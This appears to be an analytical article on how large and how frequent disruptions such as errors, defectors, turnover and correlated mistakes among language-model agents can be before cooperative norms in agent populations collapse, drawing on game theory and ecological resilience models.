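# How often cooperative norms in agent populations can be disrupted before they collapse

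## What counts as a disruption and what counts as a collapse

A cooperative norm is a shared expectation that the members of a group will cooperate when each would gain by not cooperating. When someone violates the norm, other members maintain it by refusing to deal with the cheat, complaining, or cheating in return. Fishing communities, for example, have norms about how much each boat may catch. Researchers now look for such norms among language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to choose their actions. Biologists study the same incentive to cheat in bacteria, which have no expectations.

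Every such population suffers disturbances: members make mistakes, agents arrive who never cooperate, and newcomers replace old members before learning what the others expect. A norm can survive some disturbance. How much depends on both the size and the frequency of the disturbances, since a new one may occur before the population has recovered from the last. Few studies have varied the frequency, and comparing them requires some agreement about what counts as a disturbance and when a norm has permanently collapsed.

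### Two social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. The smallest one, the prisoner's dilemma, has two players who choose simultaneously. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, rescales the payoffs so that mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns 0. The two payoffs that can still vary are those for defecting against a cooperator and for cooperating against a defector.

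| A player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −*l* |
| Defect | 1 + *g* | 0 |

Here *g* is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and *l* is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are positive, so defecting earns more whatever the partner does, and two strangers who meet only once have no selfish reason to cooperate.

Repeated interaction can give players a reason to cooperate. Suppose two players meet again after each round with probability δ, and one of them cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. A partner who always cooperates earns 1 per round, for an expected total of 1/(1 − δ), while a partner who defects earns 1 + *g* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore earns at least as much as defecting if δ is at least *g*/(1 + *g*). With *g* = 1, the players need at least an even chance of meeting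 again.

This calculation takes the partner's character for granted. Let *p* be the chance that the partner is a conditional cooperator, and suppose that all other partners always defect. Conditional cooperation then earns *p*/(1 − δ) − (1 − *p*)*l*, because a defecting partner inflicts the loss *l* once before the cooperator gives up. Constant defection earns *p*(1 + *g*). The two are equal when

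*p* = (1 − δ)*l* / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + *g* − *l*)).

With *g* and *l* both equal to 1, the break-even value of *p* is about 11% when δ is 0.9, 33% when δ is 0.75 and 67% when δ is 0.6. *p* can also be read as the share of conditional cooperators in a large population whose members gradually switch to whichever strategy earns more. Cooperation then earns more and spreads when *p* is above the break-even value, and defection does when *p* is below it. This value is therefore the tipping threshold between two stable states. Each state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. When the threshold is low, cooperation has a wide basin, so the population can lose many cooperators before defection starts to spread.

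Laboratory behaviour follows this formula loosely. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. Cooperation was very high in a game with δ = 0.875 and *g* = *l* = 1/3, where the threshold is about 5%, and very low in a game with δ = 0.75, *g* = 1 and *l* = 8, where the threshold is 80%. Repetition makes cooperation worthwhile against a conditional cooperator in both games. But some games with thresholds below one half also had little cooperation, so the formula is better for ranking situations than for predicting what a given group will do.

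It also covers only two strategies and leaves out mistakes. Whether a threshold exists can depend on how members respond to violations. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) models agents who keep meeting strangers and see only how many defections each stranger has on record. In one example, agents lose the cooperation of others after a single recorded defection, and the population ends at the same level of cooperation wherever it starts. When it takes two recorded defections, with the same error rate and lifetimes, whether cooperation stays high or low depends on where it starts.

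Many dilemmas involve a stock that everyone draws on. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation for language-model agents. In one scenario, five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month the remaining fish double, up to that limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock never regrows. The fishers can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100, but any one of them would earn more this month by taking 20.

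Not every simulated resource has such a point of no return. In the shared-resource game of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a depleted stock grows back whenever everyone cooperates. Under the game's growth rule, a stock at a fifth of its capacity passes nine tenths after seven rounds of full cooperation. A group in this game can therefore recover from depletion that the fishers could not.

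### Norms and conventions

A convention is a shared choice from which nobody gains by deviating alone. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) gives the example of the Spanish adverb for "only", which most writers spelt "solo", then "sólo", then "solo" again. The catch limit differs from a convention because a fisher who breaks it alone gains ten tons of fish.

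Norms and conventions still have much in common. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Rules We Live By* that a norm turns a social dilemma into a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do. People come to prefer complying when they expect enough others to comply and think that others expect it of them. If the expectation fails, they go back to the original dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of an honest community. Its members meet a lone thief with hostility and perhaps expulsion, but if a large group of thieves moves in, people stop expecting honesty and lose their reason to be honest. Repeated play leads to the same two stable states without changing people's preferences. Ye and Zino therefore treat "norm" and "convention" as interchangeable for modelling, while noting that groups often enforce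 norms by punishment.

That is reasonable for the general shape of the dynamics but risky for the numbers. Suppose there are two equally good words for a thing, and speakers earn 1 when their words match and 0 when they do not. Each speaker does best with the word that more than half of the others use, so the tipping threshold is one half. In the dilemma above, the threshold moved from 11% to 67% when only the chance of meeting again, δ, changed. If δ falls below one half, no share of cooperators is large enough to sustain cooperation.

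Planted agents also affect their neighbours differently under a naming convention than under a cooperative norm. Someone who insists on an unpopular word loses out in every failed exchange. A permanent defector earns 1 + *g* from each cooperator it meets until the others respond, so agents who imitate success will imitate the defector. The size of the minority that overturns a naming convention in an experiment is therefore poor evidence about how many defectors a catch limit can withstand.

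### Errors, committed agents and turnover

Four kinds of disturbance recur in models and experiments. Random errors are wrong moves by agents who meant to cooperate, or wrong entries in a record of their conduct. A shock is a sudden loss of cooperators or of the shared resource. Committed agents, such as permanent defectors, behave the same way whatever the others do. Turnover is the rate at which newcomers replace departing members.

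| Disturbance | Size | Frequency | Duration | Agents affected at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and shocks | Wrong moves, or amount of the resource lost | Chance of an error per move, or rounds between shocks | Usually one move or one round | One at a time for independent errors, many for a shock |
| Committed agents | Their share of the population | How often new ones arrive | Until they leave or others exclude them | All together if an experimenter plants a group |
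| Turnover | Share replaced on one occasion | Replacements per round | Each departure is final, and the flow may never stop | One at a time, or a whole cohort |

An average error rate doesn't show whether agents err independently or together. If each of 100 agents errs independently in 2% of rounds, two agents err in a typical round, and ten or more do so in fewer than one round in 10,000. If all 100 instead err together in one round out of 50, the average is still 2%, but cooperation falls to zero in that round. A norm that withstands independent errors for years may not survive one such round. Copies of the same language model could plausibly err together, because they tend to behave alike.

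How long a disruption lasts matters just as much. Ecologists distinguish a pulse, which passes and leaves the underlying conditions as they were, from a press, which shifts those conditions for as long as it lasts. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) reviews both. In an agent population, a single error is a pulse and a permanent defector is a press. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) describes a disruptive event by its probability and magnitude, which is enough for a brief shock but leaves out how long a defector stays.

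Experiments often change several of these things together. Piatti and colleagues let four agents fish for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and knew nothing of the earlier months. This is a kind of turnover, because the newcomer did not know the norm, but the newcomer was also a planted defector. In one run it cut its catch after the others talked to it, so it was not strictly a committed agent. The experiment added only one newcomer, at one moment, so it does not show how the frequency of disruptions matters.

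Studies of disruption frequency also need the recovery time, which is how long an undisturbed population takes to return to a given level of cooperation. Recovery time helps determine the resilience boundary, the curve that separates the combinations of shock size and spacing that cooperation survives from those that make it collapse. Where defection spreads by example, studies also need the reproduction number, which is the average number of further agents that one defecting agent leads to defect.

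### Dips, lower levels and collapses

In the lake example, suppose one fisher takes 20 tons in the first month while the other four take their usual 10 each. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80 by the start of the second month. After that, the stock depends on what the fishers do. The table gives the stock in tons at the start of each month.

| From month 2 onwards | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Outcome |
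|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five take 6 tons until the lake is full, then 10 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Temporary dip |
| One goes on overfishing and takes 16, the other four take 6 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | Lasting lower level |
| All five take 10 tons, as before | 100 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 | Collapse |

The lower level lasts only as long as the overfishing. If the fifth fisher cuts their catch to 6 tons, the lake is full again a month later. In the bottom row, the overfishing ended after one month, but the stock kept falling. A collapse is a fall in cooperation that does not reverse when the disturbance stops, and an empty lake counts as one because it leaves nothing to cooperate over. The fishers in that row kept to their old limit until the fish ran short, so a researcher who counted only breaches of the limit would have recorded one violation followed by full recovery. Whether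 a study detects a collapse can therefore depend on whether it measures conduct or the resource.

Cooperation below 100% is not in itself a collapse. In the model by Clark and colleagues, errors keep damaging the records of agents who try to cooperate, and even the best steady state includes some agents whom nobody will help. A population can sometimes recover from a collapse if a large enough push carries it back over the tipping threshold, though that push may have to be larger than the disturbance that caused the collapse.

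The three rows are identical through month 2, and a smaller shock can go unnoticed for longer. If one fisher takes one extra ton once, and all five then go back to 10 tons each, the monthly stock runs 100, 98, 96, 92, 84, 68, 36, 0. The shortfall doubles every month because the catch stays fixed while the regrowth shrinks. A study that stopped at month 4 would show only a minor dip.

Averaging over the period makes this worse. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues score resilience partly by dividing the area under the disturbed curve by the area under an undisturbed reference curve. From month 2 to month 5, the doomed lake averages 92.5% of its full stock, while the lake that has settled at 80 tons averages 80%. The doomed lake therefore rates as more resilient by this ratio, even though it is about to collapse.

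Actual studies run this risk to different degrees. GovSim counts a group as surviving if its resource lasts 12 months, which is long enough to catch gross overfishing. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that groups whose first harvest exceeded 70% of the stock typically lasted only one or two months. But a group that survives 12 months may still be heading for collapse. If the single extra ton in the example above were taken in month 7, the group would still count as a survivor at month 12, and the lake would be empty by month 14. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), human groups sharing slowly regrowing apple trees stayed resilient under almost all disruptions over 1,000 steps, four times the original length. The study did not test language-model agents at that length because those groups had used up their apples within 250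 steps.

In general, no fixed observation period is long enough to establish that a norm is stable. *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) describes systems that look stable throughout the observation period and later shift although nothing outside them has changed. Human customs can behave similarly. Ye and Zino recount that footbinding in China persisted for more than two centuries after official efforts to abolish it began in 1665, then disappeared within about 30 years from the 1910s.

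*Long-Lasting and Slowly Varying Transient Dynamics in Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) shows that the opposite mistake is possible, because a population can stay near zero long enough to appear to have collapsed and then recover. A fall in cooperation in the last rounds of an experiment may also be unrelated to any disturbance, because players who know that the game is about to end have no future cooperation left to protect. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe this late breakdown as a hallmark of games with a fixed end.

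## How recovery time limits the frequency of shocks

A norm that could survive a single shock can still collapse if the next one comes too soon. Ecologists face the same problem with storms, fires and harvests. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2018) shows how to calculate the shortest gap between shocks that a system can survive. The method alternates between a flow, in which the system recovers undisturbed for a fixed time, and a kick, a shock that instantly moves it by a fixed amount. After many repetitions, the system has either settled into a steady cycle of loss and recovery or escaped from its basin of attraction.

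### A fishery under two harvesting schedules

The main example is a model fish stock that grows to 100 kilotonnes if nobody fishes and dies out if it falls below 20. A stock of *x* kilotonnes grows at a rate of *x*(1 − *x*/100)(*x*/20 − 1) kilotonnes per year. A full stock survives any single harvest of less than 80 kilotonnes, because more than 20 remain.

Meyer and colleagues compared two harvesting schedules that both take an average of 48 kilotonnes a year. When 12 kilotonnes are taken every 3 months, the stock settles into a cycle between about 85 kilotonnes just before each harvest and 73 just after it. When 40 are taken every 10 months, the stock collapses. According to the growth equation, the stock needs at least 2.8 months to regain 12 kilotonnes, so 3 months is just long enough, but it needs at least 10.4 months to regain 40, so 10 months is slightly too short.

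The surviving stock is also more fragile than it looks, because the threshold of 20 kilotonnes, 80 below a full stock, applies only when nobody is harvesting. One extra loss of 35 kilotonnes would take the stock below 54, and the quarterly harvests would then make it collapse. By the same equation, even an extra loss of 19 kilotonnes would lead to collapse, whether it came just before or just after a harvest.

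Meyer and colleagues draw the stock's resilience boundary by plotting the largest survivable shock against the gap between shocks. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens towards 80 kilotonnes, since the stock cannot recover from a single larger loss, however long the gap. Because the curve flattens, increasing the harvest and the gap in proportion can make a survivable schedule collapse the stock.

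The boundary between survival and collapse is easy to calculate when a single variable describes the system and its growth rate has one peak. For each shock size, the shortest survivable gap is the time the system takes to regain the loss from the level where it recovers fastest. With a longer gap, there is some level at which each recovery more than makes up for each loss. A population above that level never falls below it, because a population that starts higher than another stays higher. With a shorter gap, the population ends every cycle lower than it began, until it crosses the threshold.

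A second model stock has the same full size, threshold and speed of recovery from very small losses, but it grows more slowly at the levels in between. It can therefore tolerate only smaller harvests for any given interval between them. Similarly, someone who measured only a norm's tipping threshold and its recovery from one small shock could badly misjudge how often it can withstand larger ones.

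### The same calculation for a norm

Let *x* be the share of agents who cooperate, and suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*x* − *a*), with *a* = 0.5.

Cooperation then spreads when more than half of the agents cooperate and shrinks when fewer do. The repeated prisoner's dilemma leads to this equation if agents copy one another at a rate proportional to the difference in earnings. The threshold is one half when *g* = *l* = 1 and the chance of meeting again is two thirds. The equation is an assumption about how agents learn, and the numbers below are calculated from it, not measured in real populations.

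Each shock turns a share *k* of the cooperators into defectors, so *x* drops to (1 − *k*)*x*. These defectors may later learn to cooperate. Replacing a share *k* of all agents with newcomers who defect at first has the same effect.

The time needed to climb back from (1 − *k*)*x* to *x* is the integral of 1/[*y*(1 − *y*)(*y* − 0.5)] between those two levels. Partial fractions split this expression into terms that are easy to integrate:

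1/[*y*(1 − *y*)(*y* − 0.5)] = −2/*y* + 2/(1 − *y*) + 4/(*y* − 0.5).

The recovery time is therefore

*T*(*x*) = 2 ln(1 − *k*) + 2 ln[(1 − (1 − *k*)*x*)/(1 − *x*)] + 4 ln[(*x* − 0.5)/((1 − *k*)*x* − 0.5)].

Recovery is slow at both ends of the range. Near full cooperation few defectors remain to be won over, and near one half the two strategies earn almost the same. The quickest recovery lies in between, at *x* = 1.5/(2 − *k*), where the formula simplifies to

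*T*min = 6 ln[(1 + *k*)/(1 − 2*k*)] + 2 ln(1 − *k*).

In Meyer and colleagues' model, each shock subtracts a fixed amount, whereas here it removes a proportion. Their argument still applies, because when two populations lose the same proportion, the one that started higher stays higher.

The table gives the shortest gap between shocks that cooperation can survive, for several shock sizes, and the average loss per time unit at that gap. The last column compares schedules that all remove 5% of the cooperators per time unit on average.

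| Share of cooperators lost per shock (*k*) | Shortest survivable gap | Highest tolerable average loss per time unit | Outcome at an average loss of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | About 16*k* | 0.0625 | Survives |
| 0.1 | 1.70 | 0.059 | Survives (one shock every 2 time units) |
| 0.2 | 3.71 | 0.054 | Survives (every 4) |
| 0.3 | 6.36 | 0.047 | Collapses (every 6) |
| 0.4 | 10.65 | 0.038 | Collapses (every 8) |
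| 0.5 | None | None | Collapses (every 10) |

The top row is the limit in which shocks become a steady loss of cooperators. The growth rate per cooperator is (1 − *x*)(*x* − 0.5), which peaks at 0.0625 when three quarters of the agents cooperate. Cooperation can survive as long as the loss rate per cooperator is no higher than this peak.

With shocks of 40%, the tolerable average loss is only about 0.038. Part of the drop occurs because two shocks of 20% leave 64% of the cooperators, while one of 40% leaves 60%. Measuring each loss as −ln(1 − *k*) corrects for this, but the tolerable rate still falls from 0.0625 to 0.048. A large shock does extra harm because it leaves the population close to the threshold, where recovery is slowest.

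Replacing agents in large batches is therefore riskier than replacing them gradually if newcomers defect until they learn the norm. In this model, a population can absorb four batches of 10% every 6.8 time units, but a single batch of 40% only every 10.65 time units.

Regular shocks also make an additional loss more dangerous, as in the fishery. With 10% shocks every 2 time units, cooperation cycles between 89% and 80%. Just after a shock, an extra loss of 18 percentage points causes collapse, whereas it would take a loss of 30 points if the regular shocks stopped.

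Shocks that come slightly too often can take a long time to destroy the norm. If a fully cooperative population loses 30% of its cooperators every 6 time units, cooperation just before each shock stands at 100%, 95%, 92%, 90%, 89%, 87%, 85%, 83%, 80%, 75% and 60%. The eleventh shock takes it below one half, and after that it would keep falling even if the shocks stopped. If the shocks come every 7 time units instead, cooperation just before each shock settles at about 95%.

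### What sets the time unit

The equation doesn't specify a unit of time, so if agents learn twice as fast, every gap in the table halves. Learning speed depends on how often agents reconsider their behaviour and how strongly differences in earnings influence them, and both could vary enormously between bacteria, people and programs.

One way to convert the model's time units into rounds is to observe an undisturbed recovery. In the model, cooperation takes 2.17 time units to climb from 70% to 80%. If a real group needed 20 rounds for the same climb, one time unit would be about 9 rounds. Shocks of 10% would then have to be at least 16 rounds apart, and shocks of 40% about 98 rounds apart. This conversion works only if the group's recovery also follows the assumed curve at other levels of cooperation, and the two fish stocks differed in that respect.

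Faster learning can also make collapse more likely. Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory*, simulated networks of 100 agents in which 10% started as defectors and agents were more likely to copy the strategies of higher earners. When earnings influenced copying more strongly, recoveries were faster, but collapses were also faster and more likely. In the equation above, changing the speed doesn't affect the odds of collapse, because the threshold stays at one half.

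A lower threshold lets a population withstand more frequent shocks. If the chance of meeting again is 0.9 instead of two thirds, the threshold falls to 11%. At the same learning speed, shocks of 40% then need to be only 2.7 time units apart instead of 10.65. For a group that can change its incentives, lowering the threshold may help more than spacing out the shocks.

### Slower recovery as a warning sign

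As a population gets closer to the resilience boundary, it takes longer to recover from any extra loss. With 30% shocks every 10 time units, about 8% of a small extra loss remains after one full cycle. With shocks every 7 units, 44% remains, and at the boundary, where shocks come every 6.36 units, all of it remains.

Ecologists call the general effect critical slowing down, and it also occurs when conditions gradually worsen without regular shocks. Researchers can test for it by lightly disturbing a population from time to time and measuring whether it takes longer to recover. When they can't do this, they look for indirect signs in ordinary records. Slower recovery makes successive measurements more alike and lets fluctuations build up, so both autocorrelation and variance should rise.

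Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, using a simulation of 100 agents. Each agent either gave up some of its payoff to give every neighbour a benefit three times as large, or gave nothing. Newcomers copied the strategy of an existing agent, usually a successful one, and linked to each of that agent's neighbours with probability *q*. Raising *q* made the network denser, which gave defectors more cooperators to exploit. For each value of *q*, the researchers ran 20,000 trials in which they added one defector to a fully cooperative network and recorded what happened.

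Cooperation was almost impossible to invade over a wide range of *q*, then failed abruptly. As *q* approached that point, the network took longer to get rid of the defector. Among models of cooperation, this one matches the prediction most closely, though the scoring probably exaggerates the match. The return rate is one divided by the recovery time, but it was scored as zero whenever the defector took over. The median return rate would therefore fall as collapses became more common, even if the surviving networks recovered as fast as before.

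The return rate and the other indicators were most accurate close to the threshold, when the least time is left to act. Some gave moderately accurate warnings from further away. Most also worked in simulations where defectors arose repeatedly by mutation. But the researchers gradually changed how newcomers formed links, and did not map how large and frequent shocks could be before cooperation collapsed.

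Experiments with yeast support the theory but show that the warning depends on what researchers measure. Some yeast cells make an enzyme that breaks down sucrose, and nearly all the resulting sugar drifts away to other cells. Defecting cells eat this sugar without making the enzyme. Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, grew both kinds together and diluted the cultures every day. At dilutions above about 2,000-fold, both populations died out.

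Chen and colleagues followed 30 cultures at each of eight milder dilutions and estimated how much of a deviation from the usual mix remained a day later. The fraction was 0.83 at a 1,333-fold dilution and approached 1 just before the point of collapse, as expected in theory. This calculation combined the numbers of cooperators and defectors. For either strain alone, recovery time and autocorrelation did not rise significantly, but the variation between cultures did. The number of cooperators increased as conditions worsened because they faced fewer competing defectors.

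A population can also lose resilience while its size stays nearly steady. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, which used the same kind of yeast, an invasion by defectors shrank the total population by less than 10%, yet the population became less resilient. In the network game in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (2014), large outbreaks of defection interrupt almost full cooperation. The share of cooperators similarly gave no clear warning of the change from a steady state to oscillations, but a second variable did.

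Slowing recovery has been a less reliable warning of collapse outside the laboratory. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied honey bee colonies, some of which later collapsed. Their mathematical models of a colony did slow down before collapse, but detecting this took more frequent measurements, over a longer period, than beekeepers normally have. In real hives, the expected trends in temperature appeared in colonies that survived as well as in those that collapsed. A falling average temperature separated the two groups slightly better, though still not well. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reached a similarly negative conclusion about lakes in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

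Machine learning hasn't made collapse easy to predict. Yang and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network to predict whether cooperation in their simulations would recover or collapse. When earnings strongly influenced copying, both outcomes were common, and predictions from the first 30 to 100 updates were right only about 60% of the time. Each update replaces one agent, so 100 updates amount to a complete turnover of the population on average. Predictions from 500 or 1,000 updates were more accurate. When earnings had little influence, accuracy was high regardless of the number of updates, but mainly because collapse was rare. The networks were poor at identifying the few runs that did collapse.

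Slowing recovery is a reason to investigate, but normal recovery is only weak evidence that a population is safe. Theory predicts that recovery slows when a population drifts gradually towards a threshold. Proverbio and colleagues point out that a sudden shock may come without this warning. In the model above, a fully cooperative population could recover quickly from every small disturbance and still collapse after losing 60% of its cooperators at once.

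### Irregular shocks, a second variable and memory

The calculation assumes evenly spaced shocks of equal size, but Meyer and colleagues proved that it is still useful when sizes and gaps vary at random within fixed limits. A population that survives the worst combination, with the largest shock always following the shortest gap, survives every random sequence within those limits. If it collapses even under the mildest combination, with the smallest shock always following the longest gap, it collapses under every such sequence. In the norm example, a population that starts at full cooperation survives any sequence of shocks of at most 20% that come at least 4 time units apart.

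The boundary does not determine the outcome between these cases, and the average gap between shocks can be badly misleading. Two 30% shocks in immediate succession reduce cooperation from 100% to 49% and start a collapse, however long the average gap is. Independent random errors have no guaranteed minimum gap, so for them one has to estimate how long the norm is likely to last.

In a model with one variable, a longer gap between shocks is never worse, but Meyer and colleagues show that it can be with two. They applied identical pulses of fresh water to a simple model of Atlantic Ocean circulation that tracks temperature and salinity. With 0.1 time units between pulses, the model strayed for a time into the basin of the opposite circulation pattern but settled back in its original one. With a full time unit between pulses, it settled in the opposite basin. After a pulse, the system moves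 away from its resting state for a while before returning, and the longer gap gave it time to reach a point where the next pulse did more damage.

Cooperation often involves a second variable, such as a shared stock or the agents' reputations. The yeast populations spiralled back to their usual mix, so the effect of a second shock could depend on when in the spiral it came. In such systems, waiting longer between shocks may not always be safer, and finding out requires measuring the path of recovery.

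The model also assumes that a population at 80% cooperation recovers in the same way whether it has been through one shock or twenty. Real agents might become less trusting after repeated violations, or they might get better at spotting defectors. Near the boundary, even small changes of this kind could determine whether the norm survives. In the model, the norm survives if the population loses 20% of its cooperators every 4 time units, but it would collapse under the same schedule if each recovery took 8% longer. Only experiments that vary the number of shocks can show whether a given population's recovery becomes slower or faster.

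## How long a norm survives random errors

A single random error rarely endangers a norm, because the other agents usually keep cooperating and the one that erred soon rejoins them. Eventually, though, enough agents err in the same round to push cooperation below its tipping threshold, and the norm collapses without any outside shock.

### Counting the errors needed

Economists call the theory of such random errors stochastic stability. It began with Foster and Young (1990), Young (1993), and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993). In the last paper's model, higher-earning strategies spread through a finite population, but agents can also switch strategy at random in any period.

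Suppose that each agent errs independently with probability ε per round and that everyone then responds to the share who cooperated in that round. Let *m* be the smallest number of simultaneous errors that takes cooperation below the threshold, and let *K* be the number of different sets of *m* agents in the population. The agents in any one set all err with probability ε^*m*, so when errors are rare, the norm falls in a given round with a probability of roughly *K*ε^*m*. It therefore lasts about 1/(*K*ε^*m*) rounds on average. *K* depends on the size of the population but not on the error rate, so this time grows in proportion to ε^−*m* as errors become rarer. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, calls *m* the radius of the basin of attraction.

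If a norm collapses when at least half the group errs in the same round, a group of ten has a radius of 5. When each agent errs in 10% of rounds, five or more err together about once in 610 rounds. Cutting the error rate to 1% lengthens the average wait to about 41 million rounds. Some groups lose their norm much sooner than average. At the 10% error rate, one group in ten loses it within 65 rounds. A group of fifty has a radius of 25, and at that rate 25 or more of its members err together only about once in a trillion rounds.

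These figures assume that agents correct an error by the next round. Slower recovery does more harm, as it does with regular shocks. If each error lasts two rounds, an agent defects 19% of the time, and at least half of a group of ten defect in about one round in 38.

Errors can also bring a norm back. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with *g* = *l* = 1 and a 0.75 chance of meeting again, cooperation spreads when more than a third of the agents cooperate. In a group of ten, seven agents must err in the same round to destroy the norm, but four defectors cooperating by mistake can restore it. With a 10% error rate, the norm lasts about 110,000 rounds on average and returns about 78 rounds after it falls. If the chance of meeting again drops to 0.6, the threshold rises to two thirds, and the norm lasts about 78 rounds on average and takes about 110,000 to return.

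As errors become rarer, the population spends almost all its time in the state that takes more errors to leave. When there are two strategies, everyone in that state uses the risk-dominant one, which is the better choice for an agent whose partner is equally likely to use either. Conditional cooperation is risk-dominant when its tipping threshold is below one half.

That ranking depends on agents erring equally often in both states. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that other error rates can reverse it, as *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Norman, 2003) recounts. In the group of ten, a norm with a radius of 4 and a 1% error rate lasts about 500,000 rounds, longer than one with a radius of 7 and a 10% error rate, so reducing errors can compensate for a high threshold.

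### How a small cluster can spread

At one round per second, a trillion rounds take more than 30,000 years. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016) note in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* that the wait grows exponentially with the number of agents when agents respond to the whole population and err at a constant rate. In the example, adding ten agents lengthens the wait roughly 200-fold. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines what a large population does if any two members are equally likely to meet. The long-run prediction may then never come true in practice. If such a population already cooperates, independent errors alone will almost never end the norm.

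A norm can collapse far sooner if agents respond only to their neighbours. In Ellison's model, agents stand in a circle and usually choose the best reply to the two beside them. Suppose that defecting is the better reply to one cooperator and one defector. If two adjacent agents defect by mistake, both will usually keep defecting and the agents on either side will usually join them, so the stretch of defectors grows at both ends. Two adjacent errors are enough to start this in a circle of any size, and a larger circle has more places where it can start. With 1,000 agents and a 1% error rate, some adjacent pair errs together about once in ten rounds.

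Only the risk-dominant strategy spreads like this. If the tipping threshold is a third, an agent with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour does better by cooperating, so the mistaken pair soon switches back. Local interaction makes norms with thresholds above one half collapse sooner, but it helps norms with lower thresholds recover.

Contacts with distant agents can stop a small cluster of agents using the risk-dominant strategy from growing. Ellison and colleagues analysed a circle in which each agent responds to its two neighbours and two randomly chosen agents. The risk-dominant strategy is the best reply only if at least two of these four use it. Without errors, small clusters shrink from the edges and disappear. But the researchers proved that with an error rate above 6.5%, most agents adopt the risk-dominant strategy within a time that does not grow with the population.

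A norm can also fall in stages. Suppose that destroying it takes six errors, but the population can settle halfway after three, and leaving that halfway state takes three errors in either direction. With a 1% error rate, the wait is then on the order of a million rounds instead of a trillion, because the six errors need not all happen at once. Ellison showed that such stable intermediate states speed up change in general. A population of loosely connected teams might lose its norm in this way, one team at a time.

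### Errors that language models share

All these waiting times assume that errors are independent, but language models' errors often are not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of exam questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

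These percentages show which mistake models make when they fail, but how long a norm lasts depends on how often they fail together. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring that in a hiring simulation with 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently.

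Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 15 models from nine companies failed together. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixed set of tests and 0.38 on a harder one, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always fail together. All 15 models failed together on about 3% of questions. Fifteen models with independent errors would do so on only one question in 33,000, even if each were wrong half the time. Errors were more strongly correlated between copies of a single model, averaging 0.68 in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

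A formula in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes it possible to rework the earlier example. In a share ρ of rounds, a common cause affects everyone, so either all agents err, with probability ε, or none do. In the remaining rounds they err independently, and enough of them err to end the norm with probability *P*. The norm then falls in a given round with probability

ρε + (1 − ρ)*P*.

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. The table gives the expected number of rounds until the norm collapses, assuming that each agent errs 10% of the time and that the norm collapses when at least half of them err in the same round.

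| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Ten agents | Fifty agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 610 | About a million million |
| 0.01 | 380 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 87 | 100 |
| 0.4 (roughly Chen's 15 models) | 24 | 25 |
| 0.68 (copies of one model) | 15 | 15 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 removes nearly all the protection that a large group had. At 0.4, fifty agents are hardly safer than ten, and adding a million more would not help. For eleven agents with a 5% error rate and a correlation of about 0.99, the formula in *The Six Sigma Agent* gives a failure rate of almost 5%, about the same as for one agent. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that such a group would fail only a few times per million tasks.

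Exactly how long a norm survives depends on how the errors are related, which the average correlation does not fully describe. Chen proved that groups with the same error rates and pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members fail at once. On one mathematics test, all 67 models in a larger pool failed together on 5.2% of problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pair predicted 2.3%. The size of that excess is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems.

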